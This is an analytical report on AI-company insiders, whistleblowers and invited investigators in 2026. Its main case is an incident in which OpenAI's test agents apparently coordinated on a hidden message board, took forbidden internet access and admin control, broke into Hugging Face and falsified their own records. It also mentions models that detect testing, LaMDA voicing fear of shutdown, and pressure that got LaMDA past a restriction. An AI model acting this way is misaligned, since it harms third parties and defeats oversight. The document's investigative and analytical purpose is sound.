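The claim about code comes closest to disclosing a non-public fact about company practice. People already knew that AI wrote much of the labs' code, but companies don't publicize that their engineers have stopped reading it carefully. If a model can insert a flaw into the software that trains or monitors its successors, careless checking is a safety problem. But in the published reports of his testimony, Coxon named no team, date or type of code. He may have meant disposable scripts for experiments, or the systems that keep models contained. Anyone with access to a company's review records could find out by measuring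 how long engineers spend on each change before approving it, and how that has shifted as AI has written more of the code.

Coxon's remark about tests was less new. Anthropic and others had already published cases in which a model wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being tested. Coxon would have seen such text himself, but saying that models "know" they are being tested is an interpretation of it.

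Coxon's admission that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety is easy to believe, because it weakened his case. It doesn't clear the company, since a pretraining researcher might not hear about a dropped test. But it shows that his accusation of irresponsibility rested on the decision to race at all and on where he expected the race to lead. Readers who heard only that a whistleblower had left could easily have assumed that he had caught the company doing something wrong.

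Coxon's report of what his colleagues believed was the best corroborated. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes two of them. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10% within a decade. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Both gave their own views first-hand, though Marks could only report how his seniors felt.

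The belief was already public, however. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Coxon's new claim was that executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but he didn't say which executives or what he had heard them say.

According to paddo, Hubinger's endorsement and the number he gave turned a resignation into a disclosure. That seems right only in the sense that they disclosed what insiders believed. Hubinger more usefully said that Anthropic had no plan that was clearly on track for aligning superintelligence (getting it to pursue the goals its developers intend). He was in an excellent position to know this, although Anthropic had already written in 2023 that nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to be reliably safe.

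Coxon disclosed no document, unreleased test result or specific incident, and only one vaguely described practice. Confidentiality obligations may explain some of this. Turner's testimony at the same hearing was more specific. He said he had sent Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, 25 pages of contract terms and oversight measures to try to stop a deal with the Pentagon, and that Google had signed while senior policy staff were still reviewing them. Turner knew first-hand that he had sent the pages, and Google's emails would show whether the review had finished. One of the council's bills, described in The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026), would give whistleblowers a share of the fines from violations they report. Such a reward would encourage testimony like Turner's rather than forecasts, which don't report violations.

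### How Anthropic, Congress and the critics answered

Anthropic's official statement referred to its strong safeguards. According to paddo, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN on September 13 that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". In an essay published a day earlier, Amodei had argued for pacing AI development, which he said did not mean halting training. He and Coxon therefore agreed about much of the danger but not about what to do. Nobody at Anthropic appears to have publicly confirmed or denied the later claim about code.

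*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress called for action. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar promised a bill to pause advanced AI, Representative Ted Lieu promoted his bill for a mandatory "kill switch", and Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee. Republican leaders showed little urgency, and the House had only four working days left before the election. An anonymous senior Democrat said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that extreme predictions usually damage the credibility of those who make them.

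Some coverage may overstate what Coxon changed. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the resignation with bringing Senators Ted Cruz, John Thune and Amy Klobuchar together on a safety bill, but Thune was already working on the bill in July, according to a Reuters report in BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026). Reuters did find that the resignation drew a broader reaction than earlier warnings from staff.

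Some critics dismissed the warning outright. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, called the extinction claim "absolutely preposterous" and blamed the culture of the labs. That culture can explain why people believe the claim without showing that it is false, but Hamiel's point weakens the evidence from Coxon's colleagues. Anthropic attracts people who already worry about AI, Coxon among them, and they spend their days talking to one another. Their agreement shows what people at Anthropic think, but they didn't reach that view independently.

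Others suspected marketing, since both companies were preparing to go public and talk of immense power might attract investors. That explanation doesn't fit Coxon well, given the equity he gave up. Saying that the company has no plan clearly on track to make its product safe would also be an odd way for an employee to attract investors.

Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, made a more substantial objection. Risk analysts often multiply a hazard, the value of what is exposed to it, and how vulnerable that is. Benthall thought the warnings made clear that everyone is exposed but described the hazard only as "AI". Coxon's posts are open to this criticism. Someone who predicts that humanity will lose control should say which systems would take it, and how, so that others can look for weak steps in the argument.

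### Lemoine and LaMDA

Lemoine was a software engineer in Google's Responsible AI organization. In the fall of 2021 he began testing LaMDA, Google's unreleased conversational language model, for discriminatory or hateful speech. He came to believe it was a person. After Google executives rejected his claim, he took it to the *Washington Post* and in June 2022 published what he called an interview with LaMDA. Google put him on leave for breaching confidentiality and dismissed him in July.

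In the interview, LaMDA's answers described it as a person with feelings and a deep fear of being turned off. The version that Lemoine circulated inside Google included a note explaining that he and a collaborator had combined nine conversations and sometimes reordered the exchanges to make them easier to follow. They said they had edited some of their own questions but never LaMDA's answers.

That was honest of them, but readers couldn't see what Lemoine and his collaborator had cut, and a chatbot's answer depends heavily on the question and on everything earlier in the conversation. One of their questions also began by assuming that LaMDA would like more people at Google to know it was sentient. Festinger's observers had influenced believers in a similar way, by arriving with dreams that fit the group's beliefs. The effect was probably stronger with LaMDA, since Google had trained it to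 continue whatever conversation it was given. Google had already shown that LaMDA could speak as something it wasn't, in a demonstration where it talked as the planet Pluto.

Google said that a team including ethicists and technologists had reviewed Lemoine's concerns and found no evidence that LaMDA was sentient and a lot of evidence against it. It also said that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA, and that it knew of nobody else who had made such claims. Outside researchers mostly agreed with Google. The linguist Emily Bender argued that people imagine a mind behind fluent text because they are used to text that comes from minds. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the claim "nonsense on stilts". Janelle Shane, who writes about AI's oddities, asked GPT-3, another language model, similarly leading questions and got it to describe life as a squirrel.

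Google had a commercial interest in its answer, and outsiders couldn't examine the review. But Lemoine's access didn't settle whether LaMDA was sentient either. LaMDA had learned from human writing, in which people often describe their feelings, so it would probably have produced such descriptions whether or not it felt anything. Lemoine could hold more conversations than an outsider, but they would all have had this problem. Looking inside the model might have helped more, but there was no agreed theory of which internal processes would amount to sentience.

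The *Post*'s reporter, Nitasha Tiku, also talked to LaMDA, and it replied that it did not think of itself as a person. Lemoine said it was telling her what she wanted to hear, because she had treated it like a machine. He may have been right, but the same explanation would account for all of LaMDA's replies to him. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, had similar access to LaMDA and had been deeply impressed when he talked to it, but he was one of the executives who rejected Lemoine's claim.

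Lemoine did make some observations that others could check. He later wrote in *Newsweek* that Google had meant LaMDA not to give religious advice, but that he got it to tell him which religion to join by making it act anxious. If another tester had managed to do the same, it would have shown that a user could get around one of Google's restrictions by pressuring the model, which matters for safety whether or not LaMDA felt anxious.

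### What an insider's position adds

Insiders deserve a lot of trust about events they witnessed and the mood of their workplace. Coxon is a good source on how people around him talked about the endgame, and Lemoine on what LaMDA wrote to him. Their jobs give them much less authority on questions that outsiders can examine using the same arguments. A pretraining researcher has no special knowledge of most of the factors that determine whether AI will escape human control, which include how capable models become, whether researchers learn to align them, what governments do and how much power people hand over.

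Outsiders had also reached some similar numbers without inside information. Nolan cites a 2022 survey by AI Impacts in which the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome from AI at 5%, or 10% when asked specifically about losing control of it. Hubinger's estimate covers only ten years, while the survey set no deadline, so his figure implies more risk than a direct comparison suggests. Still, researchers were giving such figures years before anyone had seen the models Hubinger works with.

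The best argument for taking insiders' forecasts more seriously is that they know about results the public hasn't seen. OpenAI told reporters in September that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. A pretraining researcher there could see early measurements months before outsiders learned anything about the model. That should help them forecast what AI will be able to do next year. It may also help a little with longer forecasts, if the unreleased results show that progress is speeding up or that safety methods are failing.

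But insiders can be overconfident. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport remembers hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months from runaway self-improvement. A secondhand story about one person is weak evidence, and critics are more likely to remember the insiders who were wrong.

In a fair test, insiders and outsiders would answer the same questions in advance, with deadlines and clear rules for deciding the answers. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose an insider gives an 80% chance that a model will pass a hacking test by June, and an outsider gives 40%. If the model passes, the insider scores 0.04 and the outsider 0.36. If it doesn't,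 the insider scores 0.64 and the outsider 0.16. Insiders would need to do better over many questions, because one good score could be luck.

A company could test whether unreleased results explained the insiders' advantage by showing those results in confidence to some of the outsiders. If those outsiders then caught up, the advantage would have come from the information, which companies could share by publishing more. If they didn't, insiders might be better at interpreting such results.

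Coxon's warning has a deadline, the end of 2027, but researchers could test it only if he said what would count as events slipping beyond human control. No one would survive to check a correct forecast of extinction, so researchers would have to judge insiders by their shorter-term forecasts. But someone who is good at predicting next year's test results may be no better than anyone else at predicting extinction.

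## Three accounts of the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI

Jacob Coxon cited the attack on Hugging Face to support his warning, but he gave no first-hand account of it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later published a technical report on the incident and let outside researchers investigate it. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, two of whom had worked on its own investigation. They then publicly described how the company had treated them.

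The most damaging facts about OpenAI's conduct before the attack came from its own report. The outside researchers learned a lot about what the agents had done, but had agreed not to assess how the company responded. The dismissed staff revealed little about the incident, though their dismissal may affect how much future investigators can learn.

### The missed warnings

Hugging Face announced a break-in on July 16. OpenAI didn't yet know that its own agents were responsible, and the next day it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its data was safe. It found out on July 20, when the two companies compared stolen credentials, and told the public a day later. Hugging Face then published a 23-page account. Fortune (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's update at the time had seven bullet points. For about a month, the public learned more from Hugging Face, which had its own records of the attack,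 than from OpenAI.

Two longer reports came out on August 26: OpenAI's technical report and the outside researchers' report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risk of people losing control of AI, worked with Redwood Research, another AI safety organization.

OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but since May some had been leaving messages in a software service they shared, which both reports call the message board. Staff noticed signs of trouble three times before the break-in.

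| When | What OpenAI's staff saw and did | OpenAI's report | METR's report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Disclosed | Outside the agreed dates |
| June 27 | Responders traced an alert to a test whose agents were using the message board; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop | Disclosed | Missing from the timeline, though within the agreed dates |
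| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the service; OpenAI rebuilt it, and tests restarted on July 7 | Disclosed | Disclosed in outline |

In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) listed all three warnings among the details from METR and Redwood's investigation. But the first two came from OpenAI, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reported. The mistake makes the outside investigation look better at exposing the company's failures than it was.

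The June warning is the most revealing, because staff had found the right test and let it continue. METR's timeline skips from June 26 to July 4. The investigators saw only one transcript from before July 6, and OpenAI assured them that they were missing no critical steps in between. That may have been accurate if it referred to steps the agents took. But the decision on June 27 to let the test continue was clearly critical to explaining why OpenAI didn't prevent the attack.

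OpenAI wrote only that the tests "resumed" on July 7, after the July 5 warning, but METR wrote that OpenAI approved the restart. Neither report says who approved it or whether they knew about the message board.

OpenAI said that the message board's existence was "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" in early July, yet its responders had identified the board on June 27. If both statements are true, some staff knew about the board while the leaders who needed to know did not. This kind of compartmentalization can happen without anyone wanting to keep a secret. The explanation is also convenient for the leaders, and an outsider would need the incident records and staff messages to check it.

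OpenAI's admissions are believable because they embarrass the company. Its plans for improvement also give clues about what went wrong. OpenAI promised to clarify who can decide to pause a test and to specify which teams must respond to an incident. Companies seldom promise to clarify what is already clear, so the on-call staff in June may not have known who was supposed to decide whether to pause the test.

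OpenAI's claims about its new safeguards deserve more caution. It wrote that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, OpenAI said in October that when it replayed the events, the monitors raised the alarm more than 30 hours ahead. But OpenAI expanded this monitoring after it knew what to look for, and the June alert had already led staff to the test, but the test continued. A more relevant change is the new rule that staff should pause a test if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false.

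Constantin describes a letter from members of Congress that cites a *New York Times* report of a further warning. Months before the attack, two OpenAI employees reportedly told executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. According to the letter, OpenAI had not mentioned these warnings when it answered earlier questions from Congress on August 31.

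OpenAI's report supports part of this account. In it, the company acknowledges that its monitoring of models' reasoning had focused more on staff who used AI for coding than on research tests like those that led to the attack. So the employees seem to have been right about the gap, whether or not anyone listened to them. The allegation about the executives' answer is more serious because, if true, it would show that release dates affected how carefully OpenAI tested its models. The public evidence is still secondhand, but an email or meeting note from the time could settle the matter.

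### What the investigators could see

METR had been calling for independent investigations of this kind. The Decoder reported that METR wanted AI companies to log cases of agents misbehaving and have the worst ones investigated, ideally by outsiders. METR and OpenAI agreed on terms on July 29, the day after METR published a more detailed proposal.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research did the work. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits.

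OpenAI limited the period they could examine to June 26 through July 13. This excluded the first warning in May and the days after July 13, when agents got further into OpenAI's own systems. The two sides agreed on seven questions about the agents: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, why they did it, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the design of the test had contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question. It was reasonable, and many of the test's tasks did turn out to be impossible, but it also draws attention to the test and away from the people running it.

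The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to fix the problem. The investigators spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, but about the agents and the data. A complaint from one of them about launch pressure would have been outside the scope of the report.

The investigators also spent most of the project working with incomplete data.

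| Visit | Data available | What they could establish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 29–31 | About 80 agent transcripts, then about 200 more; the full message board came late on the last day | Too little for confident conclusions |
| August 5–6 | About 285 transcripts | The transcripts held only a minority of the relevant activity, which OpenAI later put at roughly 30% |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 transcripts | The data now held slightly over 90% of activity on the main message board in the week of the attack |

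On August 3, between the first two visits, they asked OpenAI for a much broader set of records. They offered to go ahead without the full set if they could describe the gaps in their report. OpenAI accepted, saying the full set would take substantial extra time to compile. In their next draft, they wrote that they had seen a minority of the activity, and OpenAI then invited them back to look at far more. The prospect of seeing that limitation published may have encouraged OpenAI to supply the data, although its own researchers were also still working out what had happened.

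The additional data changed the findings. The investigators learned only on their last visit that some agents had falsified small parts of their own records. Greenblatt later wrote, in a post that Jackson and Ford quote, that the investigators' understanding of the agents' aims had "shifted greatly" at that stage. If they had published after the two days first planned, their report would have been honest but seriously incomplete.

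The investigators never got access to the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just helped to attack another company, but it meant the investigators couldn't test whether the model would behave the same way again, or whether a different instruction would have stopped it.

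Most of the transcripts were too long for three people to read, often running to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words). The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's own model, which had also run the other 5% or so of the agents. It produced well over a thousand pages, and Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation". The investigators found that the model made mistakes and missed important points, and that its analysis often favored the agent whose transcript it was reading. They noticed no lies but weren't confident that they would have caught one.

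The investigators were unusually open about these problems and checked some of the work. In one check, they picked 100 messages at random and asked the model to find where an agent had written each one. It found the exact action for 93 and a likely author for another 6. This is good evidence that few agents were missing from the data, but it doesn't show that the model correctly described the agents' reasons.

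### Who chose the investigators and what OpenAI could withhold

OpenAI invited the investigators, set the dates and decided which records to hand over. Jackson and Ford called the three among the most respected people in their field and credited OpenAI with bringing them in. But they objected that a company with so much at stake had chosen its own investigators and decided what they saw. Cotra agreed that the public shouldn't have to depend on companies volunteering for such investigations. When an airliner crashes in the United States, a federal agency, not the airline, investigates and publishes the findings.

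The agreement also let OpenAI redact any non-public information from METR's report except the general scope and terms of the investigators' work. OpenAI limited the public report to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, although the investigators' private report to the company had included more than 100. They had to paraphrase some of the others. OpenAI also removed some figures and details of how it had trained the main model, to protect its intellectual property.

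METR dealt with this by stating on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. Readers therefore know that text is missing and how much the investigators think it matters, but they have to trust that judgment.

OpenAI sent comments or redactions four times between August 2 and August 24. In response, the investigators corrected errors and changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone. They wrote in a footnote that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they knew a report could discourage companies from inviting investigators again. They said this had affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions, but they stood by their substantive conclusions. Few investigators admit to such pressure, and the admission makes their findings about the agents more credible. But it also suggests that readers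 shouldn't take the report's mild tone about OpenAI as a judgment that the company behaved well.

METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of the company's models, which METR valued at about $400,000. This seems a smaller conflict of interest than METR's need to be invited back.

The two reports also corroborate each other less than they might appear to. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and weren't asked to confirm it, while OpenAI used their work in its own analysis. On events before July 7, METR mostly repeated what OpenAI had told it. The investigators' evidence is much stronger for the week of the attack, for which they could compare the agents' transcripts with the message board.

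### Three dismissals

The *Wall Street Journal* reported on October 1 that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. On October 8 the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, and each posted a separate account. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the incident. Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

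| | Reason OpenAI gave, by their account | Their reply | Records that could help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | He was the technical contact for METR, so talking to it was his job | His messages to METR, and any rules OpenAI had given him |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety groups, which implied that he had leaked intellectual property | He never shared any, and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it | The material before and after he edited it |
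| Wang | She had accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it | Her request, and a log of when she opened the mailbox |

OpenAI disputed their explanations, saying an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI also shared an internal memo in which a research leader strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations, such as continuing to work with outside evaluators.

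The company was less clear about whether the dismissals had anything to do with METR. Forlini writes that OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct but didn't link the dismissals to communication with METR or to the Hugging Face incident. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI said the mishandling of information went beyond the three researchers' work with an outside evaluation group. "Beyond" suggests that some of it did involve that work, which would fit what Korbak says OpenAI told him, but the word comes from NPR's paraphrase, so it is weak evidence.

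Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers, that its stated reasons concerned access to information or how the researchers handled it, and that it had invited METR in. They disagree about whether the researchers broke any rules and whether OpenAI would have dismissed them if they had been less outspoken on safety.

A later report added a possible reason. Constantin writes that OpenAI reportedly checked the three researchers' personal phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt on the encrypted messaging app Signal. Greenblatt was one of the three outside investigators. Many people use disappearing messages out of habit, and the setting alone doesn't show that anyone shared a secret. Constantin also doesn't say whether the chats were about the investigation. Still, an employer could reasonably worry about staff discussing confidential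 work in messages that nobody could later check.

The setting may also have deleted the best evidence for either side. If the messages are gone, neither OpenAI nor the researchers can show whether they contained confidential information. METR should still have whatever Korbak sent it through official channels, but it declined to comment on the dismissals.

Surviving records could show whether someone broke a rule, but probably not why OpenAI dismissed them. For instance, an email log might show that Wang opened the mailbox after her recruiting work had ended, but OpenAI could still have used this as a pretext. To find out, an investigator would want to know how OpenAI treated employees who made similar mistakes but had no connection to safety disputes, and OpenAI holds those records too. The answer could also differ for each of the three, since OpenAI appears to have given them different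 reasons.

In their letter, the lawmakers call the three "apparent whistleblowers", but that doesn't match the three's own accounts. Korbak says he was doing work OpenAI had assigned him, and all three say they never gave confidential information to outsiders. They also deny leaking concerns about OpenAI's new Astra model to The Information, which published an article on the subject on September 1. If they are telling the truth, the case is about how freely staff may talk to guests their employer has invited, which is a more ordinary matter than whistleblowing.

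Twenty House Democrats, led by Representative Greg Casar, sent the letter on October 29. They asked OpenAI to promise not to fire people who share safety information, and to answer 11 sets of questions by November 13. The questions include what the three had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. Detailed answers would be the company's first public account of the alleged violations. The lawmakers also wanted OpenAI to keep its pause on its most capable models until there was independent oversight. OpenAI said in November that the pause had run from September 20 to October 1, so it seems to have ended four weeks before the letter was sent.

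### Whether invited investigators can replace leaks

Invited investigators can do things that would be almost impossible for a hidden observer. An undercover employee on one team couldn't have collected 1,300 transcripts or reconstructed what hundreds of agents were doing at the same time. Someone who leaked a few striking excerpts would have left readers wondering how typical they were. METR's investigators could estimate how much they were missing, and they didn't have to deceive anyone at OpenAI.

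But the usefulness of an invitation depends on its terms. Evidence about OpenAI's conduct would be in incident tickets, in messages between on-call staff and in the approval to restart the tests on July 7. An outside investigator could request these records, and a broader agreement could have covered them. As it was, the public learned about the June 27 decision because OpenAI chose to reveal it, and about the executives' reported reply because somebody talked to a newspaper.

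Leaks and invited investigations therefore seem to work best together. Investigators can learn from a leak what to ask for, then check whether the leaker misunderstood something or left out an important fact. An investigator who had known about the two employees' warning in July could have asked OpenAI for the executives' reply, although OpenAI might have refused.

Investigators also need staff to explain what the records mean. The researchers METR spoke to helped it understand how OpenAI had put the datasets together, and METR praised them as forthcoming. Korbak's account could make people in similar jobs more cautious, even if it is wrong. Colleagues know that he dealt with the investigators, lost his job and says he lost it because of how he talked to them, but they can't see the evidence OpenAI says it has. In their letter, the three warned that current employees were afraid to speak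 up. They were not neutral, but the worry is plausible.

As with OpenAI's old exit agreements, outsiders could then infer less from silence. Invited investigators might not notice that staff were holding back, because an employee can answer every question politely and accurately without mentioning what nobody asked about.

OpenAI has legitimate reasons to restrict these conversations. Outside researchers often know people at several AI companies, and a careless remark about how OpenAI trains its models could help a competitor. A company that couldn't enforce confidentiality might never invite researchers in. OpenAI may also be right not to publish the details of individual dismissals. But it could publish its rules for talking to investigators without discussing the three dismissals, so that staff would know what they could safely say.

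Future agreements could go further by letting investigators speak to staff in private, without management choosing the interviewees. The company could also promise an outside review of any decision to discipline someone over those conversations. The agreement could let investigators publish a list of the subjects the company had refused to discuss. These terms would help careful employees most. They would be less help to someone who suspected that the company would find another reason to dismiss them, as Balesni and Wang believe happened to them.

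Outside evaluators may soon get more access. Anthropic was the first to commit to expanding it, and Altman said on September 12 that OpenAI would follow. The dismissed researchers describe OpenAI's commitment as a plan to embed outside safety auditors in the company. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to end its work with METR or give auditors much less access. OpenAI said on October 9 that it was still committed to bringing in outside evaluators.

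Other AI companies have the same need. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have both said their models also broke into real systems during testing. Embedded auditors could improve on six days of visits, because they might already be in the building when an alert like the one on June 27 came in. But a company that commits to more access still decides whom to admit, whether those admitted may examine its decisions, and what happens to employees who answer their questions.

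## Whether undercover research in an AI company could be lawful and ethical

AI companies set the terms for investigators they invite in. A researcher who took an ordinary job at a company without disclosing the research would avoid those terms, but would have to sign an employment contract and deceive colleagues for months. Whether this could be lawful and ethical depends on the details, so this section follows one imaginary study.

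An American sociologist with some training in programming gets a job testing models at a large AI company in California. Everything they write on the job application is true, but they don't mention the study. The sociologist signs the usual confidentiality agreement and spends nine months on a team of twelve, doing the same work as everyone else. Each evening they write notes at home on how safety results affect releases, recording the planned date, what the tests found, and who argued for going ahead. They then resign, and a year later they publish an article under their own name that disguises the company and the people.

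### The conditions for doing without consent

In the United States, the Common Rule governs research on people when a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates it, and many universities apply it to other studies too. An ethics board can waive informed consent only if it finds that a study meets all five conditions listed in HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), the health department's copy of the rule.

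| Condition | The nine-month study | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The research involves no more than minimal risk | Colleagues could lose their jobs | Fails |
| Nobody could practicably do it without the waiver | The company would probably refuse an open study, but some technology companies have allowed them | Arguable |
| Nobody could practicably do it without identifiable information | The sociologist has to know who said what to follow an argument between meetings | Probably meets |
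| The waiver won't adversely affect people's rights and welfare | Colleagues can't choose what to keep from a researcher | Probably fails |
| People receive more information afterwards, where appropriate | The sociologist could tell colleagues on leaving | Could meet |

Minimal risk means that harm or discomfort is no more likely or severe than in ordinary daily life or routine examinations. The study increases the risk to AI company staff by creating a written record of what they said, though the sociologist could argue that the increase is small because they already risk dismissal for a careless remark. The disguise is also thin, since anyone who looks up where the author used to work will know the company, and managers there will know the team. For some colleagues, losing the job could also mean losing the right to stay in the country. A guide listed in AIWI's *Publications* recommends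 special protection for AI whistleblowers on work visas and for those paid largely in equity. Colleagues who appear in the sociologist's article would be exposed in the same ways without having chosen to speak out.

A lenient ethics board might accept an account that disguised people more heavily, by merging several of them into one and leaving out small meetings, but readers could then check less of it.

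The best evidence on practicability would be a written refusal from the company. Asking for one would alert the company to the researcher, but a colleague at another university could ask instead. Boards may disagree about how much proof they need. SACHRP, a committee that advises the health department, wrote of an earlier version of the rule that boards "struggle to interpret whether and how the criteria should be applied".

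The fourth condition is hard to meet because people talk differently to colleagues than to researchers. A tester can tell a teammate that a manager ignored a result without breaking any rule, but may look like a leaker if the remark later appears in a journal. Telling colleagues about the study at the end would give them a chance to object, but one of them might tell the company, which could go to court before the article came out.

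The study fails as designed. The sociologist might instead tell staff that a researcher may be working among them that year, without saying who it is. The rule allows boards to approve altered consent like this, but only on the same five conditions. Boards also can't drop the requirement to give people the information a reasonable person would want before deciding whether to take part.

A reporter could take the same job and keep the same notes without asking a review board. The Common Rule doesn't count journalism, biography or history as research when the work focuses directly on the specific individuals it describes. This exception depends on the work's purpose rather than its risk, since the colleagues would be in just as much danger from a reporter. The sociologist can't easily use it, because the study is meant to produce general findings about how safety results affect releases. An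 exemption for harmless behavioral experiments doesn't help either. Oregon State University's *Benign Behavioral Interventions* explains that it applies only if people agree in advance.

A former employee could also do this research honestly. Suppose a tester with no research plans keeps a private work diary, then leaves to study sociology and decides to use it. They could ask each former colleague for consent before the research begins. This would satisfy Erikson's rule against disguise, but only if the tester really had no study in mind when writing the diary, and the colleagues' consent would not release the tester from the confidentiality agreement.

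Approval from an institutional review board wouldn't make a covert study lawful. The Common Rule leaves other laws in force, and it lets university officials reject a study that the board has approved. The university's lawyers would probably start with Food Lion v. Capital Cities/ABC, a case about reporters who lied to get supermarket jobs and secretly filmed how the meat was handled.

### What Food Lion won and lost

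In 1992 two ABC reporters used false identities, references and addresses to get jobs at Food Lion supermarkets in North and South Carolina. One stayed a week and the other two weeks. Their hidden cameras recorded about 45 hours of footage, some of which appeared to show staff repackaging out-of-date fish and grinding old beef with fresh. Food Lion sued over how the reporters had got the footage. It didn't sue for defamation, which would have required it to show that ABC's program contained a false statement.

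A jury found against ABC in December 1996 and set damages the next month, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Landmark Food Lion case*. The US Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit reversed most of the result in *Food Lion, Inc. v. Capital Cities/ABC, Inc* (1999).

| Claim | The jury's award | After the appeal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fraud | $1,400 | Nothing |
| Punitive damages for the fraud | $5,545,750, which the trial judge cut to $315,000 | Nothing |
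| Unfair trade practices | $1,500, which Food Lion gave up because it had to choose between this and the fraud award | Nothing |
| Disloyalty to an employer | $1 | $1 |
| Trespass | $1 | $1 |

The fraud claim failed because the lies hadn't caused the losses Food Lion complained of. The company said it had wasted money on hiring and training people who soon quit, but the reporters had never said how long they would stay, and either side could end the job at any time. Food Lion also wanted their wages back, but the court said it had paid them for doing the work, which they did well enough that one supervisor recommended rehiring one of them.

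Our sociologist would be in a better position than the reporters in this respect, having told no lies on the application and stayed for nine months. But if the contract included a signing bonus in return for a promise to stay a year, and the sociologist already planned to leave after nine months, the company could point to a false promise and a definite loss. One of the three judges, Judge Niemeyer, would have upheld the fraud verdict even against the reporters. He thought that anyone who applies for a job implies that they intend to work loyally and might stay, and that both implications were false in the reporters' case.

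The disloyalty claim survived because the reporters had worked against Food Lion for ABC's benefit while on Food Lion's payroll. The court said its rule was not a sweeping one, and that simply holding two jobs would not be enough. The sociologist could argue that a university isn't a company's adversary, and that the study might have found the company's safety testing to be excellent. But the judges listed breaking an employer's confidences among the kinds of disloyalty that courts already recognized. As ABC pointed out, its reporters hadn't done that, whereas the sociologist would have done it after signing an agreement not to.

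The trespass verdict depended on the disloyalty, since the reporters had secretly filmed in areas closed to the public. The court refused to hold that a misleading job application alone turns an employee into a trespasser. How a California court would treat someone who only took notes is uncertain, because the ruling applied the law of the Carolinas. (Filming would be worse. California generally requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation.)

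Food Lion's largest potential claim was for lost sales and goodwill after the broadcast. The court held that the First Amendment barred these damages unless the company could meet the standard for defamation, which requires a false statement made knowingly or recklessly. That should protect an accurate article about safety testing from a claim that it hurt the company's reputation, but it wouldn't necessarily protect the author from other claims. The judges discussed an earlier Supreme Court case in which a source lost his job after newspapers broke a promise to keep his name secret, and won damages from them. The Supreme Court held that the press has no special right to break promises that the law would otherwise enforce.

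The $2 that people often cite as the price of going undercover leaves out the years ABC spent in court to reach that result. The jury imposed the punitive damages on the network and two producers, not on the reporters who had lied. A university that knowingly approved a covert study might expect a company to sue it as well as the researcher.

### Confidentiality and trade secrets

The sociologist therefore faces a greater legal danger from the signed agreement than from the concealment. Such agreements usually cover far more than trade secrets, and could include a planned release date or what somebody said in a meeting. A company could ask a court for damages or for an order that the sociologist hand back the notes.

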